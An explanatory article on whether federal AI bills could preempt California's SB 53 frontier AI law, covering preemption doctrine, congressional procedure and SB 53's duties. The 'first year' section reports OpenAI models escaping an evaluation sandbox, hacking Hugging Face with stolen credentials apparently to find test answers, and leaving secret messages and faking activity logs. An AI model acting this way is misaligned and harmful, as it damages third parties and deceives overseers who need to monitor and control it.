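# Federal AI Bills in Congress and California's Frontier AI Law

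## Federal preemption and how Congress can override a state law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has regulated the companies that build the most capable AI models since 1 January 2026. Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Some of these bills would override state law. Whether SB 53 survives depends on which of them passes, if any, and on the wording of a few clauses.

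As of early December 2026, no federal statute preempts SB 53. Congress considered overriding state AI laws twice in 2025, first in a budget bill and then in the annual defense bill, and declined both times (Ropes & Gray, *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push*, 2026). In late September 2026, *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned AI's effect on electricity bills. After the elections, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) still described a federal standard as a possible result.

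### How federal law displaces state law

Congress can override a state law because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow it even when their own state's laws conflict with it. When federal law displaces state law, lawyers call it preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for legislators, explains the three forms of preemption and the leading cases.

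Express preemption happens when Congress states in a statute which state laws it overrides. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from enforcing laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". The Supreme Court held that this clause barred a state from regulating how airlines advertised their fares.

Field preemption does not require an express preemption clause. Courts infer it when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress must have meant to leave states no room to regulate. It displaces even state rules that agree with federal ones. In 1941, the Supreme Court held that Pennsylvania could not enforce a law requiring noncitizens to register with the state and carry an identification card, because the federal registration scheme was already complete.

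Conflict preemption covers state laws that conflict with federal law. The Supreme Court has given the example of a federal ban on selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state ban on selling those with less than 8%, so that no seller could obey both. Courts also find a conflict when a company could obey both laws but the state law would be an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have called on the Court to abandon this "obstacle" doctrine, but so far they are in the minority.

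Express preemption matters most for SB 53 because the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute that could occupy the field, and a duty to publish documents and report incidents rarely makes it impossible to obey another law. Implied preemption would become relevant once Congress passed substantial AI legislation. The Supreme Court has held that an express preemption clause does not rule out implied preemption, so a federal act whose clause did not cover SB 53 could still preempt parts of it.

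Judges look for Congress's purpose, mainly in the statute's text. They have sometimes started from a presumption that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare. After a 2016 Supreme Court decision, several federal appeals courts stopped applying that presumption to express preemption clauses. The Congressional Research Service lists the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, among them. If a developer challenged SB 53 in federal court there under a new federal clause of this kind, the state probably could not rely on the presumption.

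### Floors, ceilings and savings clauses

A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed. Under the federal statute on electronic fund transfers, for example, a state law does not count as inconsistent with the statute if it gives consumers greater protection. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, presents the Clean Air Act as the model for AI, with a national baseline that states can strengthen. The Act fits that description only partly, because a statute can set a floor for one subject and a ceiling for another. It also forbids states to set their own emission standards for new cars, though California alone may seek a waiver.

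A federal ceiling is a standard that states may not exceed. Drafters often create one by forbidding state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. The Federal Meat Inspection Act has such a clause, and in 2012 the Supreme Court used it to strike down California rules for slaughterhouses, even though slaughterhouses could have complied with both sets of rules. The Court has interpreted two other clauses of this type as letting states impose requirements that match the federal ones in substance and attach their own damages remedies. Under a ceiling in that form, California could probably keep enforcing the parts of SB 53 that matched federal requirements, but any stricter parts would be preempted.

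A federal rule can set a ceiling on state requirements even if the statute doesn't explicitly say so. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a plaintiff argued that Honda had been negligent in designing a car without a driver's airbag. Federal regulations let carmakers choose among several passive restraints, because the Department of Transportation wanted a mix of devices on the road while costs fell and drivers got used to airbags. The Supreme Court held that a state-law duty to install airbags would defeat that plan. In 2011, the Court declined to extend this reasoning to a rule that let carmakers choose between two types of rear seatbelt, because preserving that choice was not a significant federal objective. A federal AI rule that left developers some discretion could also preempt state laws that restrict it, depending on why the drafters left that discretion.

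Congress can limit these effects by adding a savings clause, which lists the state laws that the federal act leaves in force. AI bills often save "generally applicable" laws, such as consumer protection or nuisance law, which do not single out AI. SB 53 specifically regulates AI, so it would need its own savings clause.

The boundary of that category is also unclear. A state law written without AI in mind might still burden AI systems far more than other technologies. In *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, Bullock (2025) expects extensive litigation over such laws, with courts reaching different results. A 2015 Supreme Court case on natural gas may offer some guidance. The Court let state antitrust claims against interstate pipelines proceed because the antitrust law covered all businesses and was not "aimed" at gas companies. But that case concerned field preemption, and courts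 might read an express preemption clause differently.

Savings clauses also protect state law less than they appear to. Under the car-safety statute in *Geier*, complying with federal standards did not exempt anyone from liability under common law, the judge-made law behind most injury suits. The Court relied on that provision to hold that Congress had not expressly preempted the suit, but it still found the suit impliedly preempted.

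### Moratorium and preemption

Much of the debate since 2025 has been about a moratorium, a temporary ban on making or enforcing state AI laws. Alvarez draws the usual distinction between preemption, which replaces state statutes with federal ones, and a moratorium, which pauses state authority without nullifying the statutes or requiring a federal standard in their place. When the moratorium ends, the state can enforce its law again.

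The distinction between a moratorium and preemption is blurry. A moratorium enacted by Congress would override state law under the Supremacy Clause, as any other preemption does, and Alvarez accepts that the version that failed in 2025 would have worked in practice as broad preemption. A time limit does not distinguish the two either. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft (text released for comment before formal introduction) from June 2026, would preempt certain state laws for only three years, but it would impose federal duties on developers in the meantime. A more useful distinction is whether a proposal pairs its ban on state laws with a federal rule.

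Whether Congress also regulates AI itself may matter constitutionally. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress can regulate individuals but cannot issue orders to states. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, take this to mean that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme regulating private conduct there. The Congressional Research Service reads the case less strictly. The airline clause is worded as an order to states, but the Court accepted it because it gives airlines a right to set prices and routes subject only to federal constraints. Defenders of a moratorium without federal AI rules could argue that it gives AI developers a similar right. That argument seems reasonable, though airlines remained subject to substantial federal aviation law, and much less federal law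 would apply to AI developers.

### What one phrase changes

Small changes of wording have decided preemption cases before. In 1994 Congress reused the airline clause for trucking, barring state laws "related to a price, route, or service of any motor carrier", but added the words "with respect to the transportation of property". The Supreme Court later held that the added phrase "massively" narrowed the clause. It allowed state-law claims over a towed car to proceed because they concerned the car's storage and disposal, not its transportation.

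AI bills differ in the same way. The 2025 moratorium, as Bullock (2025) quotes it in *AI Federalism*, covered state laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The 2026 Great American AI Act covers laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", which the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Obernolte's office paraphrases as laws "specifically targeting the development of AI models". Both wordings cover SB 53. The 2025 wording would also have suspended a state law that restricts how landlords use AI to screen tenants, but the 2026 wording should not affect such a law, because the law governs the use of a system and not the development of a model.

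There is dispute over how much else the narrower phrase would preempt. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that no existing preemption statute uses "specifically regulating". He thinks it would reach fewer state laws than "relating to", which covers any law with a connection to the subject, but more than "expressly regulates", the wording of the federal anti-spam law, which covers only laws that name the subject on their face. He expects courts to consider what a state law does as well as how its drafters labelled it. In the slaughterhouse case, California had framed one rule as a ban on selling certain meat, but the Court treated it as a command to slaughterhouses. Bullock argues that, by the same logic, a state rule for chatbot operators might be preempted if they could realistically comply only by retraining the underlying model.

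*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, objects that he repeatedly writes "AI development" where the draft has "AI model development". The draft defines a model as a set of parameter values or weights, the numbers that training produces. Someone who builds an application on top of a finished model is not developing a model under this definition, although many state laws would call that person a developer. Idaho's chatbot safety law, one of Bullock's uncertain cases, requires measures such as disclosures and protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators can meet these requirements with filters, instructions to the model and account settings, and many operators do not train models.

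The reply is more persuasive about the Idaho law. Even a functional test would reach only laws that function as regulation of *model* development, and most state AI laws do not. The reply is weaker on laws that require a result filters cannot reliably deliver. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), a paper from an advocacy group, argues that the line between development and deployment does not hold because all the core safety work happens during development. That is overstated, since operators can do a lot after training, but it will be true for some laws, and a court would have to identify them case by case. None of this helps SB 53, which both Bullock and his critic say the clause would displace.

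The wording of a preemption clause also affects what it blocks. The Supreme Court normally reads a bar on state "requirements" to include common-law duties, so such a bar can block injury suits. But it read "a law or regulation" in a boating statute to cover only enacted rules, so injury suits could proceed. The White House has proposed preempting state AI laws that impose an "undue burden". According to an analysis in Just Security, that term comes from a different branch of constitutional law and has no established meaning in preemption cases.

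### Routes through Congress

An ordinary bill must pass the House by a majority, pass the Senate, and be signed by the president. If the president vetoes it, Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The Senate is usually the obstacle, because opponents can prolong debate indefinitely (a filibuster) unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. In November 2025, Republicans needed seven Democratic votes to reach 60, as Bullock noted in *AI Federalism*. He concluded that a bill overriding state AI laws would have to offer some substantive federal policy in return to have a realistic chance of passing.

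Budget reconciliation, a special procedure for bills that change spending, revenue or the debt limit, avoids the 60-vote threshold. Senate rules limit debate on these bills, so a simple majority is enough to pass them. But the Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, lets any senator object to a provision that is "extraneous" to the budget, meaning that it does not change spending or revenue, or that its budgetary effect is merely incidental to its policy purpose. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether the objection is sound, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

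A plain ban on state AI laws is a poor fit for budget reconciliation because it regulates rather than spends. Its sponsors in 2025 therefore tied it to federal broadband grants, and they rewrote the link after the parliamentarian raised concerns. Reconciliation also lets senators offer many amendments, and a simple majority can strip out a provision, as the Senate did with the 2025 moratorium by a vote of 99 to 1.

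Sponsors can instead attach the override to the National Defense Authorization Act, the bill that sets defense policy each year. The Byrd rule does not apply to it. Senators can still filibuster the bill, but Congress treats it as must-pass, so a member who dislikes one provision has to weigh that objection against delaying the whole bill. House and Senate negotiators often settle the final text late in the year, when there is little time to study an addition. The pressure to pass the bill can also work against a controversial rider, because the bill's managers have good reason to drop anything that might lose votes. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* reports that House Republicans tried and failed to add an override to the fiscal 2026 bill.

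The quickest way for the Senate to pass a bill is by unanimous consent. A senator asks the Senate to pass the bill immediately, without the usual debate or a recorded vote, and it passes if nobody objects. The Senate handles much of its uncontroversial business this way. A single objection blocks the request, but the bill remains pending, and its sponsor can ask again or seek the votes to bring it up through the ordinary process.

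## California's SB 53 and what it says about federal law

SB 53 is a narrower successor to SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that the California Legislature passed in 2024 but that never became law. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to assess whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, maintain a kill switch, and hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom calling the dangers behind the bill "hypothetical", according to a September 2026 report by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told the site they did not regret opposing it. Khanna still thinks regulation belongs at the federal level.

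Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". According to the law firm Metaverse Law, he also pointed to the standards then emerging from the federal AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration has since turned that institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

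Newsom then asked a group of experts for an alternative. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies get the means to check their claims. In July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that Wiener was rewriting SB 53 along these lines.

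Before passing the bill, the Legislature dropped an audit requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. A California State Assembly committee analysis from September 2025 calls the narrowed bill "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. His signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, justified state action by citing "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

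### Whom the law covers

GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the final text, which the state filed on the day of the signing. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or started to train such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A frontier developer with billions in investment but hardly any sales would not be a large one.

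Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to be of a listed kind:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
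- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and falls in a company's share price. Critics told CalMatters (2025) that it also leaves out disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage. They are right, but California regulates some of these harms through other laws, and a federal act aimed only at frontier models might leave those laws in place.

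### What developers must do

The law's central duty applies only to large frontier developers, which must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on their websites and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, how it responds to those capabilities, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

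The statute leaves the framework's content to the developer. For example, a company must describe how it sets its capability thresholds, but the statute sets none. The attorney general can seek a penalty when a company breaks its framework, even if nobody is hurt. A company can still avoid a commitment by rewriting it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The risk of a penalty gives companies some reason to write vague frameworks, although a very vague one might fail to describe the required subjects.

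All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Smaller developers need only include their website, a way to contact them, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. A system card, the technical document that companies often publish with a model, meets the requirement if it contains this information.

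The duty to publish a transparency report starts only when a developer makes the model available to others. A company could use a frontier model internally for months, even to do AI research, without publishing one. For this reason, large developers must also send Cal OES, the state's Office of Emergency Services, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies Cal OES in writing of another reasonable schedule. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

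All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police and need not be Cal OES. The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
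- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.

Members of the public can also report incidents, but they can't read the reports that companies file, because those are also exempt from public records law.

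SB 53 also prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead others about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

The whistleblower provisions bind all frontier developers. A company may not silence or punish a covered employee who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of SB 53. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large developers must also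 run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send a monthly update to the person who made the report.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments for narrowing eligibility in this way. An engineer who found a problem outside their job would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. That law protects employees who report violations of law, so the engineer would have the least protection when the danger was serious but the company had broken no law.

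SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. They can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for them. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under SB 53. Employees can still sue smaller developers under the whistleblower provisions.

### The clauses on federal law

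SB 53 anticipates federal regulation in several places. The most detailed provision lets a developer satisfy California's incident-reporting section by following a federal standard instead. It works in four steps:

1. Cal OES adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal standard must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its requirements for incident reporting must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. It need not require any report to California.
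2. A developer that wants to use the federal route declares this to Cal OES.
3. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If the developer falls short of the federal standard, it violates SB 53.
4. Cal OES must revoke the designation if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions. A developer can also withdraw its declaration. In either case, the state's own reporting rules apply again.

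Unlike preemption, this leaves California in control. Cal OES decides whether a federal standard is close enough to the state's, and it does not have to designate one that is. A weaker federal rule would not qualify. The provision also covers only incident reporting, so a developer that reports incidents under a federal standard would still have to provide the framework, transparency reports and summaries of internal-use assessments that California requires.

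The inclusion of guidance documents is unusual, and it could be important because federal AI policy has relied heavily on voluntary arrangements. A voluntary reporting standard from CAISI could in principle qualify. A developer that chose that standard would then be legally bound to follow it, because failing to do so would breach California law. The drawback for California is that Cal OES might learn about incidents late or not at all if developers reported them only to a federal agency.

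Cal OES does not appear to have designated any federal standard. In May 2026, its reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, sent developers to a state portal and mentioned no federal alternative. Congress had also enacted no comprehensive AI law, so there was little to designate.

A separate clause excuses a frontier developer from any duty under SB 53 that "strictly conflicts" with its contract with a federal body, but only to the extent of the conflict. For example, if a defense contract forbids a company to disclose how a model performed in a classified test, the company could leave that result out of its transparency report but would still have to publish the rest. The statute also allows companies to redact published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law, so a real conflict should be rare.

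The clause nevertheless gives federal agencies some power over SB 53 without an act of Congress. An agency could contradict a particular state duty in its contract with a developer, and that developer would then be exempt from the duty. The word "strictly" should prevent a developer from using a contract to escape duties it could fulfil alongside the contract, but no court seems to have interpreted the word yet.

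SB 53's only provision on preemption is that the law "shall not apply to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". This adds little, because the Supremacy Clause would produce the same result. By including it, California does not concede that any particular federal law preempts SB 53, and a developer would still have to show that one does. The law's severability clause is more useful to the state. If Congress displaced only the framework duty, for example, the incident-reporting and whistleblower provisions would survive as long as they could operate without it.

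SB 53 also overrides any local law adopted since 1 January 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, much as some in Congress want federal law to override California's. This shows that California's lawmakers accept the basic argument for a single set of rules, at least within the state. They can still resist federal preemption without being inconsistent, since SB 53 replaced local rules with a statewide one.

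SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of who and what the law covers. These recommendations must align with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as this is consistent with SB 53's purposes. A federal threshold could therefore influence California's even if Congress did not preempt any state law.

### What the 10^26 threshold leaves out

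Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. If Kaplan's count includes everything the statute counts, several of the world's most capable models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model.

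The statutory count includes the initial training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs) and other material modifications, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the initial run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Neither stage crosses the threshold alone, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. If the company makes a second product from the same base model with 10^25 operations of further training, the total is 9 × 10^25 and that product is not covered.

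Some kinds of computing are harder to classify. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of attempts at a task before the developer updates the model's weights. Those attempts arguably count as "computing for" reinforcement learning, but a company could argue that only the updates are training. The statute also doesn't mention the computing used to generate artificial training data, or to train a large model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. A small model trained this way could gain much of the larger model's ability and stay well below 10^26 operations.

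A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model should not become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing power the company itself "has used, or intends to use".

For Anthropic, the consequences depend on whether a provision applies to the company or to the model. "Most" allows for some models above the threshold, and a company that has trained even one such frontier model, or started training one, is a frontier developer. If its revenue is high enough, it is a large frontier developer and needs a framework, but the framework has to cover only its frontier models. Transparency reports and incident reports are also compulsory only for frontier models, though the statute encourages developers to report incidents involving other models. Anthropic could therefore release a leading model below the threshold without California requiring a transparency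 report for it.

The whistleblower chapter is an exception because its definition of catastrophic risk refers to foundation models, not frontier models. It therefore protects a frontier developer's employee who warns about a dangerous model, even one trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, if the employee meets the other conditions.

This problem was foreseeable. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that outside analysts put only a few models above the threshold, and that better algorithms could produce more capable and riskier models below it. It gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a developer whose models would not be covered, even though CAISI had found them much easier to hijack than comparable American ones. The Legislature also wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might need legislation later, but it seems not to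 have expected that models at the frontier could fall below the threshold so soon.

Outsiders also can't easily tell which models are covered, because SB 53 does not require developers to publish their compute totals. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. A watchdog group or state official who relied on those estimates could accuse a company of skipping a duty that never applied. The Department of Technology has to consider whether people other than the developer can verify a definition, and the present one is hard for them to verify.

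The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, but it can only advise, and changing the threshold would take a new statute. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, though that would also cover older and weaker models. They could instead define coverage by what a model can do. This would track the danger better, but a developer might not know until after training whether the law applied to it.

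### The first year

The major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so SB 53's first effect was to make this a legal duty. Anthropic, for example, published a framework written for the law in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. The first prominent accusation of a violation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this. Such disputes are hard for outsiders to settle because the company wrote the commitment and holds most of the evidence about whether it was kept.

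A more serious test came in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, disclosed that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. OpenAI then acknowledged that its models were responsible. According to KQED, OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the one service connecting it to the outside, reached the open internet, and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to OpenAI's test.

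Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He was clearly right about most of the statute's categories. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, which rules out the categories for stolen weights and loss of control. The statute lists autonomous cyberattacks as a form of catastrophic risk, but the known damage was far less than $1 billion.

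The category for deceptive models is less clear. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception aimed at subverting the developer's controls. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion is narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law exempts this kind of evaluation. Later in August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. That looks like deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring. It is still unclear whether the behavior demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk" and whether the models involved were trained with more than 10^26 operations. A reasonable official could answer yes or no to either question, but Snow testified before METR's findings were public, and those findings make his conclusion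 harder to defend.

Cal OES still maintains that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, it told Mission Local. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, was unimpressed, saying at the hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Wiener argues that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but that bill's audits would at least have given an outsider a regular look at OpenAI's practices. Instead, OpenAI chose which investigators to admit, and they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards had been.

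There is no public sign that California has sought a penalty under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the hack and has sued OpenAI, but the state also has powers outside SB 53. His office has been preparing for more enforcement. Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* reports that the office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Without such staff, the state would struggle to check a company's account of its own models.

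On 21 August, OpenAI itself called on California to strengthen SB 53 by extending it to models still in training or evaluation and requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its proposed definition of these incidents included conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, which closely matches the Hugging Face hack. The definition might not cover an agent that damaged another company's systems without compromising confidential information.

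The request came ten days before the legislative session ended, and lawmakers do not appear to have amended SB 53 in 2026. They passed two related bills, which WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes as among the most discussed of the session. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. These bills could eventually provide the "verify" half of the approach, but SB 53 still does not require developers to hire an auditor.

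Newsom now wants to go much further. In September he issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which blamed "inaction by Congress" for leaving the matter to California, and he convened experts to propose changes. Their recommendations, which his office announced on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would replace company-written standards with state baseline standards. They would also require independent testing and let the state order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor. Newsom called on Congress to adopt the state's framework or treat it as a minimum, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly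 on legislation.

Legislators introduced the first bills on 7 December 2026. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would lower the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents, and create the shutdown power, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, would limit the share of computing that developers devote to AI research and could cap advances in capability. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports both, expects AB 1 to pass in similar form (Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*) and considers SB 27 much more aggressive. Neither bill can advance until the Legislature returns in January. If Congress takes up preemption in 2027, it may be deciding whether to override a considerably stricter California law. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States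 Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the draft Great American AI Act could conflict with some of the new proposals.

SB 53 also requires Cal OES, starting in January 2027, to give the Legislature and the governor an annual, anonymized summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. If Cal OES has applied its narrow reading consistently, its first report may contain very little. In Washington, opponents could cite such a report to show that the law does nothing useful, while supporters could cite it to show that the law burdens developers lightly and needs a lower threshold.

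### New York's RAISE Act

New York has the second state law of this kind, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier laws, identifies two main differences: RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and it has no whistleblower provision.

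A company can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, but it must determine under each law whether an incident qualifies and deal with two state agencies. Illinois has since enacted a frontier law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have introduced bills. AEI, a think tank that generally favors free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A federal clause broad enough to displace SB 53 would almost certainly displace the New York and Illinois laws too, because all three regulate the companies that develop frontier models.

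## The 2025 attempts to freeze state AI laws

Republican leaders in Congress tried twice in 2025 to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. In the spring they put a ten-year moratorium into President Trump's budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In November they tried to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill, but gave up about two weeks later. SB 53 was still pending during the first attempt. By the second, Newsom had signed it, but it had not yet taken effect.

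### The House moratorium

On 22 May 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass the budget bill, which included the moratorium as section 43201(c). Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reproduces the text. The section would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, the committee version had said only "regulating". The added verbs probably changed little, since a law that limits or restricts AI also regulates it.

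The definitions were very broad. An automated decision system included any process derived from statistical modeling or data analytics that produced a score or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". Many ordinary credit-scoring formulas would meet this definition.

States could still enforce provisions that carry criminal penalties. They could also enforce a law that met three conditions:

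- Its primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline procedures such as permitting in a way that helps people adopt it.
- It imposed no substantive requirement on AI, such as a rule on design, documentation or civil liability. Requirements from federal law were acceptable, and so were those from a generally applicable law that treated AI like other systems doing a comparable job.
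- Any fee it charged was reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable systems.

The drafters joined these conditions with "and". Under a literal reading, a general consumer protection law would have qualified only if its main purpose was also to help AI, and hardly any such law has that purpose. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that supported the measure, interpreted the text as sparing general laws that treat AI and other technology alike. The drafters probably meant this, but a company fighting a state lawsuit could have argued for the literal reading.

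None of this would have protected SB 53, which applies only to AI developers, carries civil penalties and was not written to speed up adoption. Wiener had not yet expanded the bill into a transparency measure when Congress debated the moratorium. If California had still enacted it in its final form, the state could not have enforced the duties to publish a framework and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents, or send Cal OES summaries of internal-use assessments. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would probably have been unenforceable too, because it applies only to frontier developers.

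The whistleblower provisions had a better chance of surviving the moratorium. California could have argued that they regulate how companies treat employees, not AI models. The moratorium also forbade enforcement by a "State or political subdivision", wording that arguably did not cover an employee's own lawsuit.

California could still have passed SB 53 under the ban, which covered enforcing laws but not enacting them. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, doubted in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that states would adopt laws they couldn't enforce.

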